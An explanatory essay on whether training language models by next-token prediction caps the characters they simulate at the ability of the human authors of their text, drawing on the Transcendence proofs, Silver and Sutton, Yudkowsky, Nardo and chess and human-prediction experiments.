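# Whether next-token prediction caps simulated characters at the ability of human text authors

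## What a text predictor is and what its characters are

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. After training on very large amounts of writing, it can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including a news report, a legal brief or one side of a conversation. Suppose humans wrote all of the training text, and someone gives the model the opening of a lecture by a scientist better than any who ever lived. The model will continue the lecture, but people disagree about how good the science in it can be.

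In an interview with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that training a model to predict text might let it match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, saying that one could ask a good enough model what an imaginary person "with far greater mental ability than the rest of us" would do. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

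### Training by prediction

Models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to the next token, given the text so far. At each place in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary without seeing what follows. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability.

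The penalty that drives these adjustments is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The average penalty is lowest for a model that reproduces the writers' frequencies, errors included. Suppose the phrase "the chemical symbol for sodium is" occurs thousands of times in the training text, and that 70% of the people who wrote it continued correctly with "Na" and 30% continued wrongly with "So". A model that gives "Na" a probability of 0.7 and "So" a probability of 0.3 has an average penalty of $-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.61$. A model that gives "Na" 0.99 and "So" 0.01 has an average penalty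 of about 1.39, more than twice as high, because its penalty is almost zero when the writer was right but about 4.6 when the writer was wrong.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give the general form. The people who produced the training data are its authors; where the data consists of chess games, the authors are the players. If $k$ authors contribute equally, and author $i$ would continue the text $x$ with $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$, then the model with the lowest possible loss is their average:

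$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

This holds for an idealised learner with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model. Real models only approximate it. The formula also assumes that all the authors write about the same things equally often, but chemists, for example, write about chemistry more often than novelists do.

To produce text, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. The standard method raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and the sodium model produces "So" three times in ten. At 0.5 the share of "Na" rises to about 0.84, and at 0.1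 it passes 0.999. Near zero the software almost always picks the most likely token.

The model is the same in all of these runs, so a score on a chemistry test describes the model at a particular temperature. A low temperature favours the most common answer, whether or not it is true. If 70% of the authors had written "So", lowering the temperature would have made the output worse.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers turn a base model into a chatbot. (All three work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.) A base model continues documents, and an answer is only one of many ways it could continue a bare question. Developers can therefore format the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, and have the model fill in the assistant's lines. One early recipe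 placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. This technique, called conditioning, steers which text the model predicts by choosing what comes before it, and doesn't change the model's internal numbers.

In post-training, which covers all training after the base model, developers take dialogues with an assistant and adjust the model until the assistant's replies better fit what they want. For instance, they may make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Some post-training uses reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not a human would have written them.

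The term "next-token prediction" describes a model's training task but reveals very little about the mechanism that training produces. The blogger Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, citing Anthropic research into how a Claude model predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions along coiled curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by what amounts to rotating the curves. No programmer designed that procedure. Alexander compares this with evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction without making people think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. The comparison does not establish how capable a predictor can become, but it does suggest that a simple training task puts no obvious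 limit on the complexity of what it produces.

### One model, many characters

Human writing comes from people of very different ability, and a model can lower its loss by telling them apart. For example, the sodium phrase might appear in "I failed chemistry twice, but I'm fairly sure the chemical symbol for sodium is" or in "After thirty years of teaching chemistry I still meet students who have never learned that the chemical symbol for sodium is". A well-trained base model, using the same internal numbers for both, should give "So" a fair amount of probability after the first text and almost none after the second, because people who write sentences like the first are more likely to get the symbol wrong.

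A reader who judges by the first speaker might conclude that the model doesn't know the symbol for sodium, while one who judges by the second would conclude that it does. Whether the model knows the symbol can't be answered well until someone specifies whether the question is about the predictor, meaning the model as judged by how well it predicts text, or a simulated character, meaning the speaker whose words the model produces.

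The best-known vocabulary for this distinction comes from "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus published in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Janus called the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. In Astral Codex Ten's explanation, the model determines how texts play out according to the rules and genres of language, much as physics determines how events play out according to physical law. One model can produce George Washington, Darth Vader and the author of a romance novel as characters. If the Vader character threatens to destroy the user, the threat is evidence about Vader as people have written him, but poor evidence about the model. The word "simulator" need only mean that running the model step by step carries a text forward, not that the model contains a working copy of anybody's mind.

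Janus's essay also contains an anecdote, which Astral Codex Ten repeats, about a user who asked a GPT model, one of OpenAI's text predictors, a question and got a stupid answer. When the user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, the model gave a smart answer. A single anecdote is weak evidence about how able characters can be, but it shows why they are hard to test. A bad answer may reflect the speaker that the prompt implied, and another prompt might have produced a better speaker with the same model.

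*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. At every point in a conversation, the model holds a distribution over characters rather than one settled character. Many speakers fit the first line, and each further line makes some of them more plausible and others less. In the sodium example, the 70–30 split applies when the text gives no clue to the speaker. The sentences about failing chemistry twice and teaching for thirty years shift it in opposite directions.

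One text can also contain several characters. Marks and colleagues had a base version of Claude continue a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. Continuing the story sensibly requires modeling what each character believes and wants, as well as the story's implied author, who knows what both are thinking.

Marks and colleagues apply the distinction to finished products. They call the character whose lines the model predicts in a dialogue with a user "the Assistant", and they call the whole systems that companies deploy "AI assistants". Their persona selection model is the further claim that post-training mostly selects and refines this one character from the many the base model can already portray.

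### Three questions about ability

The imaginary lecture raises three separate questions, and each calls for a different measurement.

The first question is how good the predictor can become at giving high probability to what people wrote. Developers can measure this by computing its loss on text they kept out of the training data, without testing whether it can solve, for example, a chemistry problem.

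Another question is how well a character, meaning a speaker in the model's output, can do something that people also do, such as answering exam questions or winning a game. To test this, the experimenter has to fix the preceding text and the temperature, let the character act, and compare the result with what the human authors could do.

The last question is about the system after further training. It can be measured in the same ways as a character, but imitation of human text is no longer the only thing that shaped its output.

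An answer to one of these does not carry over to the others. A predictor could be superb at forecasting a weak student's mistakes, and the student character it voices would then make those mistakes. A weak performance by one character therefore doesn't show what the predictor could do with a different prompt. If a commercial chatbot does something no human has done, that is evidence about a post-trained system, and it leaves open whether the base model could have voiced a character with the same ability. Zhang and colleagues set post-training aside, assuming that the prediction stage has already supplied the specialised knowledge and capacities.

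In his exchange with Patel, Sutskever moves from the predictor to its characters within a few sentences. He first claims that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, then concludes that the model should be able to guess, "to a pretty decent degree", how a person more capable than anyone alive would behave. Someone could accept his claim about the predictor but reject his conclusion about the character, for whom the data contains no example, so the conclusion needs a separate argument.

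### What "more able" can mean

There are several ways a scientist could be better than any who ever lived. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways a model that imitates many people can outperform each of them. Outperforming the best single author is easier than outperforming all the authors working together, and groups of people routinely outperform their best member.

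A character can be more able than its human authors by making fewer errors. If several competent people make different mistakes, their majority vote will be wrong less often than any one of them. Abreu and colleagues call the corresponding effect in models skill denoising. The effect depends on the errors being independent, and a vote won't correct a mistake that most of the authors share. A chess character that improved in this way would play moves that its authors also play, with fewer blunders.

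A simulated character can also have wider knowledge than a human author. A chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with about equal competence, which hardly any person can do. The paper calls this skill selection, because the model in effect answers each question as an author who knows the subject would. This works only if people write more about what they understand than about what they don't. Each answer is still one that some author could have given.

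The taxonomy's third category, skill generalization, covers answers that no single author had. For example, one author may know only which town a composer was born in, and another only which river runs through that town. Neither can name the river that runs through the composer's birthplace, but a model trained on the writing of both might, if it has learned to chain such facts. This takes more than looking up the right expert, but any reader with both texts could do the same, so it is a borderline case of wider knowledge.

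Discoveries that no author could make are a separate case, which Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery and say their framework does not capture. Skill discovery is hard to separate from skill generalization, because real discoveries have sometimes come from combining two known facts, where the achievement was seeing that they belonged together. Whether an author "could" make a discovery also depends on how much time is allowed. No author could finish a calculation that takes a person four hundred years, though any of them could do it with unlimited time.

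The lecture could exceed human ability in some of these senses but not others. If it had no slips and drew on the current literature of every science, it would surpass what any past scientist could have delivered, yet it might not contain one new result. So one person can point to a chess character that blunders less than its authors, and another can doubt that any character could produce new physics, without contradicting each other.

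## The argument that human authors set the ceiling

The ceiling argument begins with how training works and ends with a limit on every character the model can voice:

1. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the distribution of human text.
2. A character's words are random draws from that distribution.
3. Random draws from that distribution are not systematically better than the work of the best author.
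4. So no character is systematically better than the best author.

The word "systematically" limits the argument to average performance over many questions or games. A single sampled answer or move can easily be better than the best author's. For example, a weak chess player sometimes finds a move that a champion missed, and a model that imitates weak players will sometimes find it too.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of cross-entropy loss, at least for an idealised learner. In the sodium example, further training on the same text would push the more accurate model back towards the human authors' error rate. Premise 2 describes ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, and only premise 3 needs a proof.

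### "Cannot exceed" and "has no incentive to exceed"

Many people hold a looser version of the argument. Cleo Nardo heard it at a housewarming party and set it out in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, where GPT-N is an imagined future text predictor. Suppose that humans wrote all the text on the internet. A model could predict that text by modelling the people who wrote it. This may be a needlessly elaborate method, but it would work, and it would take no knowledge or skill that the writers lacked. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so the genome isn't in the text and the model doesn't need to know it. Nor can anyone yet prove certain very hard theorems, so the model doesn't need to prove them either. (Nardo rejects the argument, on the ground that the text also depends on the world the writers interact with.)

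This version concludes that the model has no incentive to become more able than humans, which is weaker than saying that it can't. It's also about the knowledge the predictor needs, whereas the numbered argument is about how well characters perform.

A model can acquire abilities that its training didn't specifically require. For example, it can lower its loss on the sums in its training text by learning the rule for addition, and the same rule gives the right answer for two forty-digit numbers that nobody has ever added. So the fact that the training text never required an ability is a poor reason to conclude that the model lacks it. The example doesn't show that a model can exceed human authors, though, since any of them could do that sum with a pencil.

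*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes a more careful no-incentive claim. It argues that language models converge in performance because they approach one fixed target, the distribution of human text. Predicting that text requires a limited number of abilities, and larger models go on to master the narrower and rarer ones. The paper also notes that a very small difference in overall loss can accompany a large difference in ability. For example, elementary arithmetic accounts for few of the tokens in human text, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those tokens well. So even a slight incentive may produce a substantial skill. The paper limits its claim to imitation and says that reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text that models generate) should change what models learn.

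One commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* calls it "technically false" that a far larger predictor could not exceed human capacity, but still expects some limit on the intelligence that text prediction alone can produce. No theorem supports that expectation, and a single model with superhuman skill at one task wouldn't refute it.

### Why an average cannot beat its best member

Zhang and colleagues prove a formal version of premise 3, which they call Proposition 1. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score for giving answer $y$ to question $x$. An author who gives each answer with probability $f(y \mid x)$ has the expected score

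$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y f(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\Big],$$

where the outer average runs over the test questions. Transcendence means that the model's expected score is higher than that of every author.

The model with the lowest possible loss is $\bar{f}$, the equal mixture of its $k$ authors. Its expected score is

$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

The equality holds because the expected score is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the authors' probabilities and then scoring gives the same result as scoring each author and then averaging the scores. The inequality holds because an average is never larger than the largest value being averaged.

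Suppose one author is right 60% of the time and another 80%. An equal mixture of the two is right $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.7$, or 70%, of the time. Drawing an answer from the mixture is the same as tossing a coin to choose an author and then letting that author answer. The coin carries no information about which author is right, so the toss can't improve on always asking the better one.

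This result implies a lower limit than the ceiling argument claims. The model matches the best author only if all the authors are equally good, and otherwise it does worse. Adding a hundred authors who are each right 60% of the time would lower the model's score to just above 60%. So anyone who cites Proposition 1 to explain why characters stop at the level of the best humans also has to explain how characters reach that level.

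Conditioning is part of the explanation. If the preceding text makes clear that the better author is speaking, the model should predict only that author's answer, and it scores 80%. The character then reaches the ceiling without passing it, but only because the two authors are no longer equally likely to be answering.

### What the proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues assume that every author is equally likely to answer every question. They note that without this assumption a model might beat its best author by weighting the authors differently for each question, and they leave that case to later work.

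A small example shows how. Suppose that half the test questions are about chemistry and half about law, and that the two authors have different strengths:

| | Chemistry | Law | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Second author | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Model, if both write equally often on both subjects | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Model, if each writes nine-tenths of the text on their better subject | 88% | 84% | 86% |

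In the last row, the model matches the distribution of the text exactly, yet at a temperature of 1 its answers score six points higher on average than the better author's. Premise 3 is therefore false in this case.

Abreu and colleagues state a general condition for two authors, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be author $a$'s expected score on question $x$, and let $g(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a text beginning with $x$ comes from $a$. The model can outscore both authors only if

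$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

This means that each author must tend to write more on the questions where they do better than the other. In the example, the left side is 0.32, and the model's score is the authors' average plus half of that, or $0.70 + 0.16 = 0.86$. The better author is 0.10 above the average, so the model beats that author only if half the left side is larger than 0.10. If people wrote mostly about what they misunderstood, the left side would be negative and the model would do worse than the average author.

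The argument also assumes that the software samples at a temperature of 1. At a lower temperature, a character's words no longer come from the distribution that the model learned, so this is an objection to premise 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature can make a model outperform every author it learned from, and they test the prediction on chess. A defender of the ceiling could reply that people add the temperature after training, and that the bound still applies to the learned distribution. That's true, but people often use models at low temperatures, and the argument was supposed to cover the characters they meet.

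The proof also assumes an idealised learner that fits the mixture exactly. Real training doesn't achieve an exact fit, which weakens premise 1. An inexact fit usually makes a model worse than the mixture, but it could make the model better. A model with room for a general rule but not for thousands of individual exceptions may learn the rule and avoid some of the human authors' mistakes.

A related assumption is that every possible question has some chance of appearing in the training text. The loss doesn't constrain how a model continues a text that never occurs there. The lecture by a scientist better than any who ever lived is such a text. No author has continued it, so there is no average of authors for the model to match. How the model continues it depends on how the model generalises, which Proposition 1 doesn't cover.

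Some critics of language models think that generalisation won't get far because a model can only interpolate, that is, recombine patterns it has observed, however large it becomes. They are also claiming an absolute limit, but one that comes from the model's design and would apply whoever had written the text. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tests this claim on the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The experimenters built a task on which interpolation provably gets every test answer wrong, and a small two-layer transformer reached up to 100% accuracy. They acknowledge that transformers often do interpolate when interpolation works. One artificial task can show that the design permits more than recombination, but not how often training on human text produces it.

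Two further objections don't dispute the mathematics. In reply to the party argument, Nardo argues that some internet text comes from sources more skilled than any person, such as games between chess engines, in which case the best "author" isn't human. The other objection is that developers don't have to stop at imitation. Reinforcement learning replaces the target in premise 1 with a score, so the argument no longer applies to the finished system, though it may still hold for the base model.

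### Silver and Sutton's case for a ceiling

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, accept a limit on imitation and recommend changing the training. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they grant that imitating humans can reproduce many human capabilities "to a competent level", but argue that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". This is a forecast about many important fields, and they don't base it on anything like Proposition 1.

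They first argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. If so, progress from imitation should slow down. But running out of new data would not by itself limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote the existing data. Someone who has read every book a library has on a subject may understand it better than any one of the writers.

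They also argue that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what humans currently understand, so existing data can't capture them. This resembles the argument Nardo heard and has the same gap. An unproved theorem is missing from the data, but it may follow from axioms in textbooks. Whether a model can find the proof depends on how well it reasons from what it has read.

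Their argument from history is harder to answer, because neither a majority vote nor a better choice of author will remove an error that nearly all human authors share. They write that a system trained on human thoughts and answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. A system trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one from 300 years ago to Newtonian mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and they argue that a system that can't do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

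Still, written records sometimes contain evidence against what their authors believe. Newton's theory couldn't explain measurements of Mercury's orbit that astronomers had published more than fifty years before Einstein accounted for them in 1915. A very good reader of the physics of 1900 could in principle have made the same advance without a new experiment. But much of physics did need new experiments, and the historical argument still holds for those discoveries.

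Silver and Sutton describe a further limit set by human judges. Developers often train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. The raters judge an answer before anyone has tried it, so the model can't discover a strategy that they undervalue. Silver and Sutton call this limit "an impenetrable ceiling". It should be higher than the ceiling that authors set, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. To get past it, Silver and Sutton would reward a system for measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutor or tensile strength for a materials designer.

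Sutton went further in an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. When Patel suggested that a model must understand the world to predict so much text, Sutton answered, "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people." He argued that a language model can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. He also argued that it has no goal, and that without one, nothing counts as the right thing to say.

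Patel objected that a model choosing the next token is making a prediction, which the data then confirms or refutes. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, and gives it no information about how the world would respond. Each is right about a different stage. During training, the model's prediction is checked against the token the writer chose. When the finished model speaks as a character, its words are not checked this way. Even in training, the check covers only what someone wrote, whether or not the writer was right.

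Patel also pointed out that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, and a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He said the physical world has to be learned from experience. Patel had offered this result as a success for reinforcement learning on top of a language model, so it doesn't test how far imitation alone can go. But Sutton's answer narrows his claim to knowledge that a system can't work out by calculation.

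Sutton sounded less cautious at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. He told the audience that the method of transferring human knowledge to machines had reached its limit and could not generate new knowledge, 金 (2026) reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He again attributed this to the lack of goals and rewards, arguing that a model whose task is to behave like a person can't judge whether its behaviour is good. Two days later, according to 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, he said that agents should discover things for themselves and that researchers should stop building in what humans have already found. He conceded that nobody can yet implement the design he proposes, and that artificial general intelligence might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

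Both men now have companies that depend on this view. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*, 2026). According to The Decoder, he considers language models fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, introducing its podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, reports that they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and that Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He gives no method for measuring that fraction. The commercial interest is a reason to give the men's forecasts less weight than their arguments, which it doesn't refute.

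Sutton makes this argument most precisely in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He says discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention. A language model can produce variations, and some may be both new and good, but he says it can't identify which ones, and a new idea is lost if nobody recognises its value.

This fits the ceiling argument closely, since under both, a single draw may beat every author but random draws don't do so systematically. It also shows a way around premise 2. Someone can generate a thousand answers and use a reliable test to pick the best one, which is then no longer a random draw.

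Sutton accepts this, and credits "true creativity and true discovery" to several systems that check their own results. These include AlphaGo, which plays Go, AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which checks whether code runs and passes its tests. His criticism applies to models that generate text without evaluating it as they go. The Decoder adds that it is still unclear how far such checking can extend beyond games, programming and other tasks with a clear test.

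## Why predicting a text can take more skill than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that predicting a particular text is generally harder than producing a realistic one. A writer can put down whatever comes to mind, while a predictor has to work out what that was. His argument challenges the version of the ceiling argument that Nardo heard at a party, which assumes that a model needs no more skill to predict a text than its author needed to write it. However, it concerns only the predictor's ability and leaves open how able the simulated characters are.

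### Easy to write, hard to predict

Yudkowsky begins with a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write a line, an author picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8051, 83, 97". A predictor that has seen only 8051 has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. If it tried the primes in order, it would reach 83 on the 23rd division. (It would be quicker to notice that 8051 is $90^2 - 7^2$, or $(90-7)(90+7)$.) The author needed only one multiplication, and so would the predictor if the line gave the primes first.

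Partial skill helps with numbers this small. If every prime in the list has two digits, there are 21 candidates, so a predictor using only that fact gives 83 a chance of about 1 in 21. A better predictor rules out every prime below 80, because the other factor would have to be larger than 100. That leaves 83, 89 and 97. A predictor that can factor the product narrows the choice to 83 and 97, since the author might have put either first. Each improvement lowers the loss. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still quick, but no known method could factor the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky grants that no GPT will be able to factor products of very large primes.

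His next case is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters that gives no usable clue to the original. Anyone can run one on a sentence and post the result. To predict the sentence from the string, a model would have to break the function, and cryptographers design these functions so that the hash of a nearly correct guess looks no closer to the target than the hash of a wild one. Hashes and large primes show that prediction can be far harder than writing. But they are poor evidence about what a model will learn, because training improves a model in small steps and these tasks don't reward partial progress.

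Scientific papers are a more realistic case. The scientists ran an experiment and wrote down what happened, but a predictor that has read only the methods section has to forecast the result. As a commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* pointed out, if people could do that, they wouldn't have needed the experiment. News reports are similar because a journalist records an event that perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

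AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor notes both. A crude model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To predict the later course of many such cases accurately, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had. Here a slightly better theory gives slightly better predictions, so training can improve the theory in small steps.

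However, case histories may not contain enough information to identify the right theory. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) argues that very many hypotheses can fit the same text, especially when it has many authors and is noisy. Scientists run experiments to rule hypotheses out, but a model that learns from a fixed body of text can't. Even a perfect reasoner might then have to split its probability among several theories of the disease. This limit depends on the evidence in the text and may be above or below what the doctors understood.

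Two of Yudkowsky's other cases concern the writers themselves. People spend hours or days polishing a text, and a model has to predict each word of it straight away. He mentions a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write. People also make mistakes without meaning to, while a predictor has to anticipate which ones. A child who thinks that 0.35 is larger than 0.4, because 35 is larger than 4, needs only that false rule. A model that predicts a whole class's homework needs the correct rule as well, and some idea of which children have learned it. (It could then play the child's part, as an actress might, without sharing the mistake.)

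### Small experiments on the same gap

Sutskever argued that if a model can predict the murderer's name in a mystery novel just before the detective reveals it, the model must have worked out the answer from the evidence. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, and so never had to work out the answer.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce experiments in which a very simple program produces the text instead of a novelist. In one, the program starts with a random row of 32 cells, each either 0 or 1. It updates the row four times by a fixed rule that sets each cell's new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The language model is then given the starting row with the first few cells missing and has to predict the final row.

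A few lines of code can produce this data, but predicting it well requires working out what the missing cells could have been. The models approached the lowest possible loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of missing cells. That growth is consistent with trying every possible combination of values for those cells and ruling out the ones that contradict the output.

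An easier task used sequences made from eight distinct symbols. The program drew each 512-symbol sequence using a table of the probability of each symbol following each other symbol. It had the full table, so it didn't need to estimate any probabilities. The model saw only part of the table, followed by the sequence. It learned to use the probabilities it had and to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far, and its final loss matched the best achievable by combining the two methods.

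Finzi and colleagues offer these results as evidence against the view that models trained on human data can't surpass human intelligence. They say one could "reasonably believe" this view from the standard mathematics of prediction. The experiments show that a model can learn a procedure that the source of its data didn't use. But the source was a short program, and a person could estimate the missing probabilities too, so the models didn't exceed human ability.

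### The world as an author

In reply to the party argument, Nardo argues that human text also depends on the world people write about. He suggests it is better to imagine that the whole universe wrote the internet, and that humans are the part of the universe that touches the keyboard.

Nardo's example uses Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person. A human may have typed out the games Stockfish played against itself, but a model needs to play at Stockfish's level to predict the moves as well as possible. To test whether a model has learned to do this, Nardo suggests giving it the heading of a game between two Stockfish engines and the moves so far, then playing whichever move it predicts. If the moves chosen this way are strong, the model has learned chess in the sense that matters.

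He adds that the design of current models may not allow this, and claims only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule it out. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also separates this claim from the question of whether current designs, training methods and data are good enough.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested something close to Nardo's example. They took the positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, their software ran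 the model on every legal move and chose the one with the highest predicted value. Stockfish searches through possible continuations to make its estimates, but the transformer does no explicit search.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish under the time limit used to produce the training data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the model's lower rating against programs. People often resign lost positions while programs play on, programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The model also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the positions appeared in training, so memory can't explain the score.

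This experiment shows that a network can learn from a superhuman source by prediction. It doesn't show a model surpassing a human source, because Stockfish made every judgement about the moves and people supplied only the positions. The model also remained weaker than Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues write that their method is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", the program that labels the data.

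Ruoss and colleagues also used richer training data than the game records Nardo imagined, which show only the move Stockfish chose. When they trained a smaller model to predict just the best move, it solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, while a model of the same size that learned the value of every move solved 83.3%. Most of the difference seems to come from the number of training examples, since each position has one best move but around thirty legal ones.

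### Whether the task is "harder than being a human"

Yudkowsky summed up his argument by calling it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs' training task is harder than being an actual human. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that text prediction is not capped at human level, but rejected this argument for it. Comparing the difficulty of a task with being a human looked to him like a type error, because the two are different kinds of things.

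Kulveit pointed out that the human brain can also be described as having a prediction task, which is to predict its next sensory input. Doing this perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood, as would predicting the internet perfectly. Astral Codex Ten draws the same parallel and suggests that children learn addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". On this view, humans and GPTs both face tasks of unlimited difficulty but differ in the data they receive, how they are built, and how much computation they have.

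Setting someone a hard task doesn't make them able to do it. Kulveit imagined offering a reader a million dollars to solve a famous open problem in mathematics within five minutes, which would not make the reader any cleverer. In Yudkowsky's most extreme case, a person makes up nonsense words, and a mind that has read the person's entire social media history gives the next one a 20% chance. Kulveit argued that a real system with limited resources would be very unlikely to use them on that, because it would need enormous resources for a tiny gain.

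Yudkowsky replied to the same argument that Nardo had heard, saying he had made the narrower claim that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. In a later discussion of the post, one defender put the claim in terms of training, saying that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Another commenter added that this is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had intended this reading.

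On that reading the claim is correct and answers the party argument, but it is modest. If nearly every task rewards skill beyond the human level, knowing that text prediction does too doesn't help anyone forecast what a text predictor will learn. The mathematics problem is an imperfect comparison, because training changes a model after its failures, while a five-minute deadline leaves the reader much the same. Even so, training can lead to a skill only if some intermediate steps also improve the predictions, which is plausible for the course of a disease but not for a hash function.

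### People against models at predicting text

One can test whether human ability is a natural stopping point by asking people to do the models' task. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people with models that are now several generations old in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Sixty people, some from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, read random passages of web text and guessed each next token. A website showed them the right answer after every guess.

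The participants made 18,530 guesses and got 29% of them right. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 56% on the same dataset, and a model with 125 million parameters also beat every participant. Seven people each spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses and scored between 26% and 32%, so a few hours of practice didn't seem to help much. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite a neuroscience study in which 50 people together scored 28% on a podcast transcript and GPT-2 scored 36%.

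Counting correct guesses ignores how a predictor spreads its probability over the other tokens, which also affects the loss. People can't write down fifty thousand probabilities, so in a second experiment Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 participants two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one from a small GPT-2 model. Participants chose among eleven percentages to rate how likely the first was relative to the second. The researchers estimated a human loss from 1,640 of these comparisons, and it was worse than the small GPT-2's.

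The second result is less secure than the first. The calculation assumes that all people assign the same probabilities, and people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage score worse. An earlier write-up, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, acknowledges that the human estimate conflicts with the mathematician Claude Shannon's result from 1950. Shannon's figures imply that a good human reader is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 7 to 60 equally likely tokens. In the 2022 measurements, a 6-billion-parameter model scored about 12.5, which is within that range, though on different text.

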